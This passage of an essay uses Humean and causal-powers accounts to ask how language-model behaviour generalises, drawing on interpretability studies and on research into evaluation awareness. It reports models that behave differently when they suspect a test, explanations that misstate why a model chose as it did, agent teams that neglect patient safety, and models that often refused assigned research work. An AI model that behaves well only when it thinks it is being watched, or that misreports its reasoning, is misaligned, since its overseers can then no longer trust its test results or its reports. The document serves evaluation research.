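A tester who doesn't know the right answer to a lira prompt can judge whether to trust the price model's reply from the model's behaviour, on this prompt and others, and from the activity inside the network as it produces the reply. Researchers have measured how well each kind of evidence predicts what networks do in changed situations. These measurements are the closest thing to an experimental comparison of the Humean and causal-powers accounts. If something in the network makes a generalisation hold, then finding it and checking whether it is still operating should predict the network's behaviour better than extrapolating from past replies.

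The comparison cannot settle the philosophical dispute, because a Humean can use internal evidence too. Facts about a network's neuron activity are particular facts, just like facts about its replies, and a regularity such as "whenever these neurons do this, the reply is Yes" can be part of the best summary of them. The experiments can show only whether internal evidence improves predictions made from replies alone.

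### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers look for mechanisms with a method called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain its theory in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A causal model is a set of variables with rules that determine the value of each from the values of others. A neural network is itself a causal model, with its neurons as the variables. The researcher proposes a much smaller causal model of the task and asks whether it accurately simplifies the network.

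For the price task, the small model needs two intermediate variables. Let $P$ be true if the price is above the lower bound, and let $Q$ be true if it is below the upper bound. The reply is "Yes" if both are true. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, a price of 9.50 makes $P$ true and $Q$ false, and a price of 0.50 makes $P$ false and $Q$ true, so the reply to both is "No". Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 9.50 and, partway through, overwrites the part that is supposed to carry $Q$ with that part's value from the run on 0.50. Both variables are then true, so the small model predicts "Yes", although the correct reply to each prompt is "No".

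If the network's replies match such predictions for thousands of pairs, that is good evidence that this part carries $Q$ and that later steps use it. If the part carried only the final answer, the swap would have replaced one "No" with another. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

Finding the right part is the hard step, because networks rarely keep a variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. No grouping of its neurons corresponded to the steps of the obvious algorithm. The researchers found these steps only when they rotated the axes they used to describe the neurons' joint activity.

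Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose the sum of their outputs carries the variable, and the difference between their outputs carries something else. In the run to be altered, the outputs are 3 and 1, and in the other run they are 1 and 5. Swapping only the variable means taking the sum of 6 from the second run and keeping the difference of 2 from the first, which gives outputs of 4 and 2. In general, if the rows of a matrix $U$ are the directions that carry the variable (at right angles to each other and of length one), the swap replaces the internal state $r_{\text{base}}$ with

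$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{base}} - U^{\top}U\, r_{\text{base}} + U^{\top}U\, r_{\text{source}}.$$

The second term removes the old value of the variable and the third adds the new one. A program called distributed alignment search finds the directions by adjusting $U$ until the swaps produce the predicted replies as often as possible.

### From dollars to lira

Huang and colleagues used this method to locate variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary inputs, then tested whether the variables helped predict the model's success on changed inputs. They used five tasks: judging prices, picking out the name that occurs only once in a sentence, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books. They made two changes to each task. For example, they replaced American names with those of Chinese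 poets, and added a fifth option to the exam questions stating that the correct answer was A. None of the changes affected the procedure the model should use, but they lowered its accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

Each predictor had to score the model's replies by how likely they were to be right. The predictors came from three families:

- *output confidence*, the probability that the model gave to the words of its own reply;
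- *internal features chosen without causal knowledge*, where a simple classifier called a probe learns to tell right replies from wrong ones by the network's activity at some convenient place, such as the end of the prompt;
- *causal features*, which are the variables that the swaps had located.

Huang and colleagues introduced two ways of using causal features. In *counterfactual simulation*, they run the model on the lira prompt, copy the value of a variable they have located in the network, and insert it into runs on several dollar prompts that the model answers correctly. The small causal model predicts each reply, and the score is the share of replies that match. If the copied value affects the dollar runs as the result of a comparison should, the network probably made its usual comparison on the lira prompt. *Value probing* takes less computation. They train a classifier on ordinary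 prompts to read the variable's value, such as true or false, and the score is the classifier's confidence on the lira prompt.

The measure of success is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. The table shows the results for the price task.

| Predictor | Dollar prompts | Lira prompts |
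|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the opening of the reply | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the located variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On dollar prompts, the probe at the end of the prompt did as well as any other method, so a tester with only dollar prompts would have had no reason to prefer causal features. On lira prompts, that probe did little better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation lost only about 0.05. Locating the right variables helped less than checking what they do. The probe on the located variables had learned which activity there accompanied correct replies to dollar prompts, and much of that association did not carry over to lira prompts.

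An AUC-ROC of 0.856 is useful but far from certainty. Suppose the model gets 910 of 1,000 lira prompts right and 90 wrong, and the scores of right and wrong replies follow bell curves of equal width. A tester willing to reject a tenth of the right replies, or 91, would catch about 53 of the 90 errors with counterfactual simulation and about 19 with the model's confidence. So the generalisation from dollars to lira holds for most prompts, and counterfactual simulation finds somewhat more than half of the exceptions.

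Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten changed settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. It was most useful where the model was least accurate. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two worked examples from a single country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and its confidence predicted its errors nearly as well as the simulation did (0.903 against 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72 per cent, and the score for confidence fell to 0.693 while the simulation's stayed at 0.931.

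These gains depended on the scoring method and the task. When Huang and colleagues scored the simulation by the probabilities of the reply's opening words instead of by whether the reply contained "Yes" or "No", the lira result was 0.624, slightly worse than confidence. On unaltered examination questions, where the only structure they could model was the multiple-choice format, causal features did no better than confidence. The model is small by current standards, and they did not try the simulation on a version with 70 billion weights because of the computing required.

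The simulation, like the internal distance between prompts, requires a run on the lira prompt itself. Testers can therefore use it to flag a wrong reply, but not to predict how the model will do on prompts that nobody has entered.

### The inductive problem one level down

A tester could use a network's mechanism to predict its answers to prompts that haven't been run, but a claim about the mechanism is itself a tested generalisation. If the network compares amounts through $P$ and $Q$, and the currency sign affects neither, then it should succeed in yen too. However, Geiger and colleagues point out that a network may realise a variable only on the narrow range of inputs that researchers used to find it. Beebee's objection in its scope-limited form therefore applies to the claim that these directions carry the comparison, since they may do so only when there is a dollar sign.

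The results in lira are some evidence that claims about causal features extend further than claims about other internal features. Norton would count that as the right sort of fact to look for, though so far the evidence comes from a few tasks and mostly from one model. Successful swaps also don't guarantee good predictions. Huang and colleagues found that locations with more successful swaps generally gave better predictions, but this relation disappeared once nearly all the swaps succeeded. Some early layers did very well on the swap test but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the network computes the values there easily whether or not its final reply is right.

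Predictions from internal mechanisms also depend on which descriptions of the network's activity are allowed. In the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, a circuit might compute only whether the first pair matches and the final answer, which it takes directly from all four objects. Together these determine whether the second pair matches. A researcher could therefore define a variable for the second pair in terms of the other two, and even devise operations on the circuit that change it, although the circuit never computes it as a separate step. If the circuit gets its final answers from a stored list of familiar objects, that variable won't help predict how the circuit handles unfamiliar ones.

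A theorem by Sutter and others, discussed by Geiger and colleagues, makes the problem general. If researchers may redescribe a network's activity in any reversible way, however complicated, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it that is small enough to fit. The Humean has the same problem with vocabulary. Lewis had to exclude the predicate $F$ because it made any system simple. Interpretability researchers similarly have to exclude descriptions that would let them find any algorithm in any network. They mostly allow only rotations and other linear redescriptions, on the grounds that later layers can easily use what those pick out. But some small trained networks store sequences in a non-linear form, so researchers who keep to this restriction can miss real mechanisms.

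Geiger and colleagues conclude that a loose notion of implementation is enough for controlling a network, but that predicting its behaviour on new inputs requires variables "native to how the system works". Identifying those variables requires knowing how such networks learn. Someone who believes in causal powers therefore can't infer the network's powers from a successful set of swaps alone.

### Forecasts that start from behaviour

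Huang and colleagues' comparison included only one behavioural predictor, the model's confidence, which is a weak one. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, built a stronger kind for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their "Behavior Forecaster" takes as input one prompt and the model's written reasoning and answer. One version forecasts how often the model would give the same answer again, and another forecasts how much removing each part of the prompt would change that answer. For training data, they ran the model ten times on each prompt and, for the second version, ten times on each shortened prompt.

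The forecasts were scored by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if they put the cases in the right order and 0 if the predicted and actual orders are unrelated. For the model Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.653 on removals and 0.740 on repeated answers. Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model that read the same text without special training, scored 0.522 and 0.267. The written reasoning evidently contains signs of what the model will do that a reader without that training misses.

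Transfer to new data was uneven. With another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of three kinds of problem (factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems) and tested them on the third. The table gives the correlations before any training on the third kind and after up to about 600 further training steps on it.

| New kind of problem | Removals: before, after | Repeated answers: before, after |
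|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.368, 0.641 | 0.242, 0.539 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.446, 0.661 | 0.005, 0.438 |
| Word problems | 0.650, 0.846 | 0.118, 0.193 |

Without adjustment, the forecaster was useless for ranking repeated answers to logic puzzles. Much of the eventual success came from records of how the model behaved in the new conditions, and a tester has no such records before running the first lira prompt.

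The method also uses the model's internal mechanisms. Each forecaster began as a copy of the model it was to forecast, so it had the same mechanisms, and training lets it use them without anyone having to understand them. When Levy and colleagues started from random weights instead, the correlation for removals fell from 0.723 to 0.534.

A cheaper source of evidence is the model's own explanation of its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differ in at most two respects. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the first model's explanation and once without. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ the accuracy with them, the measure is

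$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the fraction of errors that the explanations remove. A rise from 70 to 79 per cent, for instance, removes 30 per cent of the errors. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent, depending on the model. The average over models was 43 per cent for cases of diabetes and only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five of the predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When only the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had accepted the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would let the car continue.

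Training can make a model's explanations more useful for predicting its answers, but mainly for the kind of change the training covers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for written reasoning that allowed another model to predict their answers to altered questions. Some of the questions contained a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The training improved detection of answers that depended on such a hint by 35 percentage points, but improved predictions about a more varied set of altered questions by only 2. The gain on hints also did not extend to hints *against* an answer, although a human reader may see little difference between "the answer is B" and "the answer is not B" as hints.

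### Internal evidence added to a behavioural record

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether internal evidence improves on behavioural evidence. An automated investigator searched real conversations for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not implement. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30 runs.

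From many such experiments they drew up claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,294 claims about Gemma without seeing the results. With only the original conversation to go on, it reached an AUC-ROC of 0.814. Three tools for reading the network's activity made no difference:

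- a model that answers questions about the activity (0.810);
- a model that describes the activity in words (0.808);
- a program that splits the activity into labelled features (0.812).

GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the verbal descriptions.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. They could also mislead the predictor. Gemma once filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", that the user had not mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activity mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

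This result is compatible with the success of counterfactual simulation. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the network's activity but not alter it, because altering it would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Huang and colleagues' best method alters the activity, and it runs the model on the changed prompt first. They also began with a causal model of each task, whereas nobody had one for Gemma's odd behaviours. Together, the two experiments suggest that reading internal activity adds little to a good behavioural record unless someone also finds out what that activity does. A believer in causal powers will welcome this, but a Humean can reply that the results of interventions are also events, and that a good summary should include them.

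Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The training carried over to conversations from a different source and to questions with planted hints. On claims from both sources of conversation, the trained models' AUC-ROC was within 0.03 of Opus's. The trained models did not seem to rely on special access to their own workings, since a different model trained on the same records predicted equally well. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for self-explanations, which removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the errors than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. They tested models without special training, so both results may be right.

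### How much of a current model anyone can explain

The price task is unusual because its two comparisons are easy to guess in advance. For most of what a large model does, nobody has a causal model to test. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers hoped to overcome this lack by mapping combinations of neurons to concepts. The maps looked clear for an artificially simple network with 512 neurons. On real language models, different teams produced different maps of the same network, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection. In practical uses such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

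More recently, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important finding but denies that it means interpretability will soon be solved. The estimate also leaves a large gap for testers, who could know what single neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them together compare two prices.

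Many interpretability researchers have lowered their aims. Astral Codex Ten describes them giving up hope that a single technique would explain everything, though it also calls the field exciting again. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one team's shift to a more pragmatic approach, using tasks that let researchers test their methods on today's models. Developers already use tools that read internal activity to investigate questions that nobody can check another way, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues observe that Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 hedge most such findings because it is hard to know how far to rely on the tools.

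A tester can therefore assess whether a model will cope with lira by looking for two comparisons and checking that they still work. There is no such list of variables to look for when the question is whether the model can run a shop's purchasing for a month, so the tester has to rely mainly on how it has behaved.

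## Behaviour in tests compared with behaviour in use

Learner drivers usually keep to the speed limit during a driving test partly because they are being tested, so an examiner can't conclude that they always do. Tests of language models can have the same problem. A model's weights are the same in a test and in real use, so a test can influence a reply only through what the model receives, such as a prompt that is too tidy or a company nobody has heard of. If a model places a sensible order for an invented shop but would have placed a reckless one for a real shop with the same stock and bills, then being in a test was part of the cause of its good behaviour.

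People use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to identify tests when asked, its unprompted remarks that it seems to be in one, or a change in its behaviour because it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that it is important to distinguish these. A test can also differ from use in ways that change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't recognise the test, for example if all the prices in the test are in dollars.

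Some algebra shows how recognition and behaviour combine. Let $r$ be the share of test sessions in which the model suspects a test, and $s$ the share of real sessions in which it does. ("Suspects" means only that the model has picked up signs of a test.) Suppose that it misbehaves at a rate $q_1$ when it suspects a test and $q_0$ when it doesn't. If tests and use differ in no other way, the rate of misbehaviour in use exceeds the rate in tests by

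$$(r - s)(q_0 - q_1).$$

For example, a model might suspect it is being tested in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real sessions, and misbehave 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 12 per cent when it doesn't. It will then misbehave in 3 per cent of tests and 11 per cent of real sessions. The gap disappears if suspicion doesn't affect behaviour or if the model is equally suspicious in tests and real use, so an evaluator needs to know how suspicion affects behaviour and how often it occurs in each setting.

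### Recognising a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has compared its own tests with real sessions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also simulated the human users and the output of the software tools in every simulation. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused the work.

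To check how realistic the simulation was, Souly and colleagues took logs of sessions in which the Institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They had a model summarise the task in each session and then ran the same tasks through their simulator. Reusing real tasks separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Most models did worse than chance when shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, so their suspicion came from the situations rather than the simulated surroundings.

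Souly and colleagues think this kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, because models probably do not yet do such high-stakes work in real use. They add that it need not spoil a test, because the same tasks would probably arouse the same suspicion in real use, so $r$ and $s$ would be about equal. This is a good argument for tasks that an evaluator can copy faithfully, but it is weaker for a real emergency, which may include details that no evaluator would think to invent.

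Models are much better at telling tests from real use when the two come from different sources. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a wording that worked well for one model could do no better than chance for another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC-ROC, here the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

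Part of this success could come from crude clues. Chats made up 76 per cent of the test transcripts but only 56 per cent of the real ones, and the rest were longer sessions in which a model used tools. A rule that called every chat a test would have an AUC-ROC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that a real session's score depends partly on which model took part. When six models judged one another's sessions, this accounted for 11 per cent of the variation, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. The same problem affects the Institute's case study, where all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the simulated sessions each judge saw were its own.

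These figures suggest roughly how large $r - s$ could be. If the scores of test and real sessions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC-ROC of 0.89 means that $r$ can exceed $s$ by at most about 61 percentage points, whatever threshold the model uses. For 0.76 the limit is about 38 points, and for the 62 per cent accuracy on matched tasks it is about 17. So matching the tasks and improving the simulation can remove much of the difference. But these limits apply only to what models can report when asked, and a model might respond to signs of a test that it wouldn't report.

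### Saying so

Most published rates of evaluation awareness count how often a model mentions being tested, which can be misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the Institute questioned the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of cases, against 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, so counting only mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

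Asking a model whether it is being tested is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model did not have while working. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for signs that they recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes prompts suggesting a real user from prompts suggesting an evaluator. In all six open models they studied, this pattern also separated ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty test, with an AUC-ROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to the honesty test expressed no awareness of being tested, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which replies did. Its correlation with such mentions stayed below 0.19, little or no better than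 for patterns chosen at random.

Donnelly and colleagues examined whether such methods can detect that a model recognises a test when it doesn't say so. They trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning, so that they could identify the prompts it had recognised. They then applied ten classifiers of internal activity and two other kinds of tool, without giving any of them information about the sign's meaning. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case, since the model relied on conspicuous clues such as the format of an exam question.

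Some recent models often mention that they may be in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. In the earlier case study, when both models wrote out their reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a test 17 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 36 per cent of the time. Differences between the tests may explain part of the rise, and considering a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. The 96 per cent figure also concerns only $r$. If the model considers the same possibility in 96 per cent of its real sessions, this suspicion creates no gap between tests and use.

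However, if a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of sessions, an evaluator has little evidence about how it behaves when it does not suspect one. About 40 of every 1,000 test sessions would be free of suspicion. If the model misbehaved in none of the 1,000, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the overall rate of misbehaviour would be 0.3 per cent, but the bound for sessions without suspicion would be about 7 per cent. Those sessions may also be unusual in other ways, for instance because their tasks are easier.

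### Acting on it

The most direct way to learn whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour is to alter the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Donnelly and colleagues review several such experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem changed internal activity associated with test awareness and found that safety-related behaviour shifted, though the size and direction of the shift depended on the model. Schoen and colleagues added passages about being tested to a model's reasoning, or deleted them, and this changed how often the model took covert actions. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models that had learned how evaluations are designed may behave more safely in them even if they never mention a test. So $q_0$ and $q_1$ differ in at least some models.

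Other results suggest that a model's ability to recognise tests is only loosely connected to how it behaves. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 37 open models could tell tests from real conversations better than chance. The best model had an AUC-ROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The study also used 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task to one small model as real or as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5 per cent of the real versions and 10.7 per cent of the hypothetical ones. Its compliance rate hardly changed, from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent, because most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous replies.

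In a further experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. Both introductions lowered average compliance, although they should have had opposite effects if models simply behaved better whenever they took a situation to be a test. Both may have made the models more cautious by drawing attention to consequences. Only 21 of the 140 differences for individual models were statistically significant, but some were large. One model complied 30 percentage points more often when told the situation was hypothetical.

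Telling a model that it is being tested is also a poor substitute for letting it infer this from, say, an odd file name, because the model may change its behaviour only when told. Nayan and colleagues compared measures of test recognition, changes in behaviour and the effects of altering internal activity. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant, a strong negative correlation between detecting tests and resisting changes of framing. They conclude that no single score for awareness reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in use.

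A model can also have a harmful tendency that shows up in an obvious test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on subtly harmful medical advice and measured how their answers to other questions changed. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed at least as much as answers to the others. This is only modest evidence, because all the questions were recognisably like tests and Kaplan doesn't rule out that recognition affected the results.

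If a current model often recognises that it is being tested, that is a reason to doubt a good test result, but it does not show that the result is wrong. It would be useful to compare the model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test. Few studies have done this for a wide range of tasks.

### Changing the surroundings

Some of the largest known changes in behaviour have no obvious connection to recognising tests. Developers mostly test a model as a single agent, a system that works through a task with software tools, but customers increasingly run several copies as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements using five versions of Claude. Every member of a team ran on the same version, and nobody gave any of them a harmful aim.

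In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 people at 4,000 dollars each. That alone comes to 108,000 dollars, which is over the 100,000 dollar limit for 100 patients. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

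Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable version, caught on average 59 percentage points less of the sepsis than programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. There Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or even how much worse it did in a team on one task, was therefore little help in predicting its behaviour in a team on another.

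Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They used a model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent tried the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it was harming patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams. Across the five models, programs by single agents scored 24 points higher for safety than those by teams. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

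This kind of analysis cannot prove that the behaviours caused the difference, but changing the arrangement gave further evidence. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification. Having programmers review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

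The conditions a model runs under can change even if there is only one copy of it. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers or reply at once. One set of questions tested whether a model would decline resources or influence that its task did not require. Kaplan compared a version trained on advice that was 75 per cent harmful with one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the first version declined 1.2 percentage points less often, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, it declined 30 points less often. Operators sometimes shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model that passed its tests could behave differently after a change that looks purely technical.

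### A judgement that could not wait

People have to decide whether to release a model or keep using it before such questions are settled. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published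 evidence suggested. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, likewise describes METR as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

It is consistent to accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it, because arguments from good behaviour and arguments from limited capability extend to new situations differently. An argument from good behaviour must show that the model would also behave well in situations that differ from the tests in unknown ways. An argument from limited capability only has to show that the model cannot do the harmful thing even under the most favourable conditions testers can arrange. If that is true, the model's motives and suspicions matter much less. This argument assumes that the test conditions were good enough to bring out what the model can do, and that the model was trying. Tests of single agents, for instance, may miss things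 that only teams of agents can do. The argument also has to be made again for each more capable model.

According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would make behavioural tests weaker evidence of alignment. Heidari and colleagues report that another outside evaluator went further than METR and declined to assess a model's alignment at all, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, according to Kaplan's references. The same model rarely mentioned being tested in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on which tests an evaluator uses.

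### A narrow generalisation or a masked power

Suppose a model behaves well in every test but badly in some real sessions. A Humean would say that "this model behaves well" is true of its tests but not of its behaviour as a whole, so the best summary of that behaviour has to distinguish tests from real use. As in the lira example, an evaluator who has only test records has no reason to draw that distinction. A believer in causal powers would say that the model had a tendency to misbehave all along, and that something in the tests masked it.

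Calling a tendency masked implies that it was present during the tests, which the Humean description does not imply. Kaplan's results illustrate how this claim could be supported. As the share of harmful advice grew, readings of the network's internal activity shifted steadily, even while the answers it gave after reasoning stayed the same. When the reasoning was switched off, the answers showed a matching shift. But a critic could reply that the model still has its original good tendency, which shows when it reasons and is masked when it answers immediately. An operator who knows what the model does in both settings does not need to decide between these descriptions.

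The sepsis task raises a similar difficulty. Better behaviour after a change doesn't show that the change removed a mask, because it may have added a new influence. Appointing a programmer to take charge of safety restored much of the testing and repairing that single agents did. This fits the idea that each agent has a power to protect patients, which dividing up the work masks. But the safety specification on its own also raised the safety score, by 15 points on average, while hardly changing how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each agent more cautious. On Cartwright's view, the safe results might come from the whole arrangement of agent, instructions and tools, and the agent might have no separate power to protect patients.

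Humeans and believers in powers would usually recommend the same next experiment. A Humean wants a record of sessions with and without the suspected feature, and a believer in powers wants to see what happens when the suspected mask is removed. Both should keep the task fixed and vary the signs of a test, the reasoning setting or the number of agents. They should also vary these in combination, since a team of agents might behave differently with reasoning off. If an evaluator has access to real sessions, both would want to know how often the model treats a session as a possible test, in real use and in tests.

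They could disagree about what to do when nobody can safely run the experiment. A believer in powers has a reason to look inside the network for a tendency that the tests may not reveal, and the readings in Kaplan's experiment show that this can work when researchers know what change to look for. A Humean might prefer to collect results from many other models observed both in tests and in use. Neither approach is reliable yet. Donnelly and colleagues' tools failed to detect recognition even in an easy case. The gap for teams of Mythos Preview was 59 points on one task and 3 on another, so even a model's own results on one task can be a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

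A shop owner who wants a model to handle purchasing can run a more modest test. They can give the model copies of last month's real orders and messages, with payments disabled, in the same team and with the same settings they plan to use. They can then let it make small real purchases and compare the two sets of decisions. If the decisions differ on similar orders, the owner should look for the cause before raising the spending limit. If they agree, the owner has some evidence about small purchases, but the model may still behave differently with larger sums.
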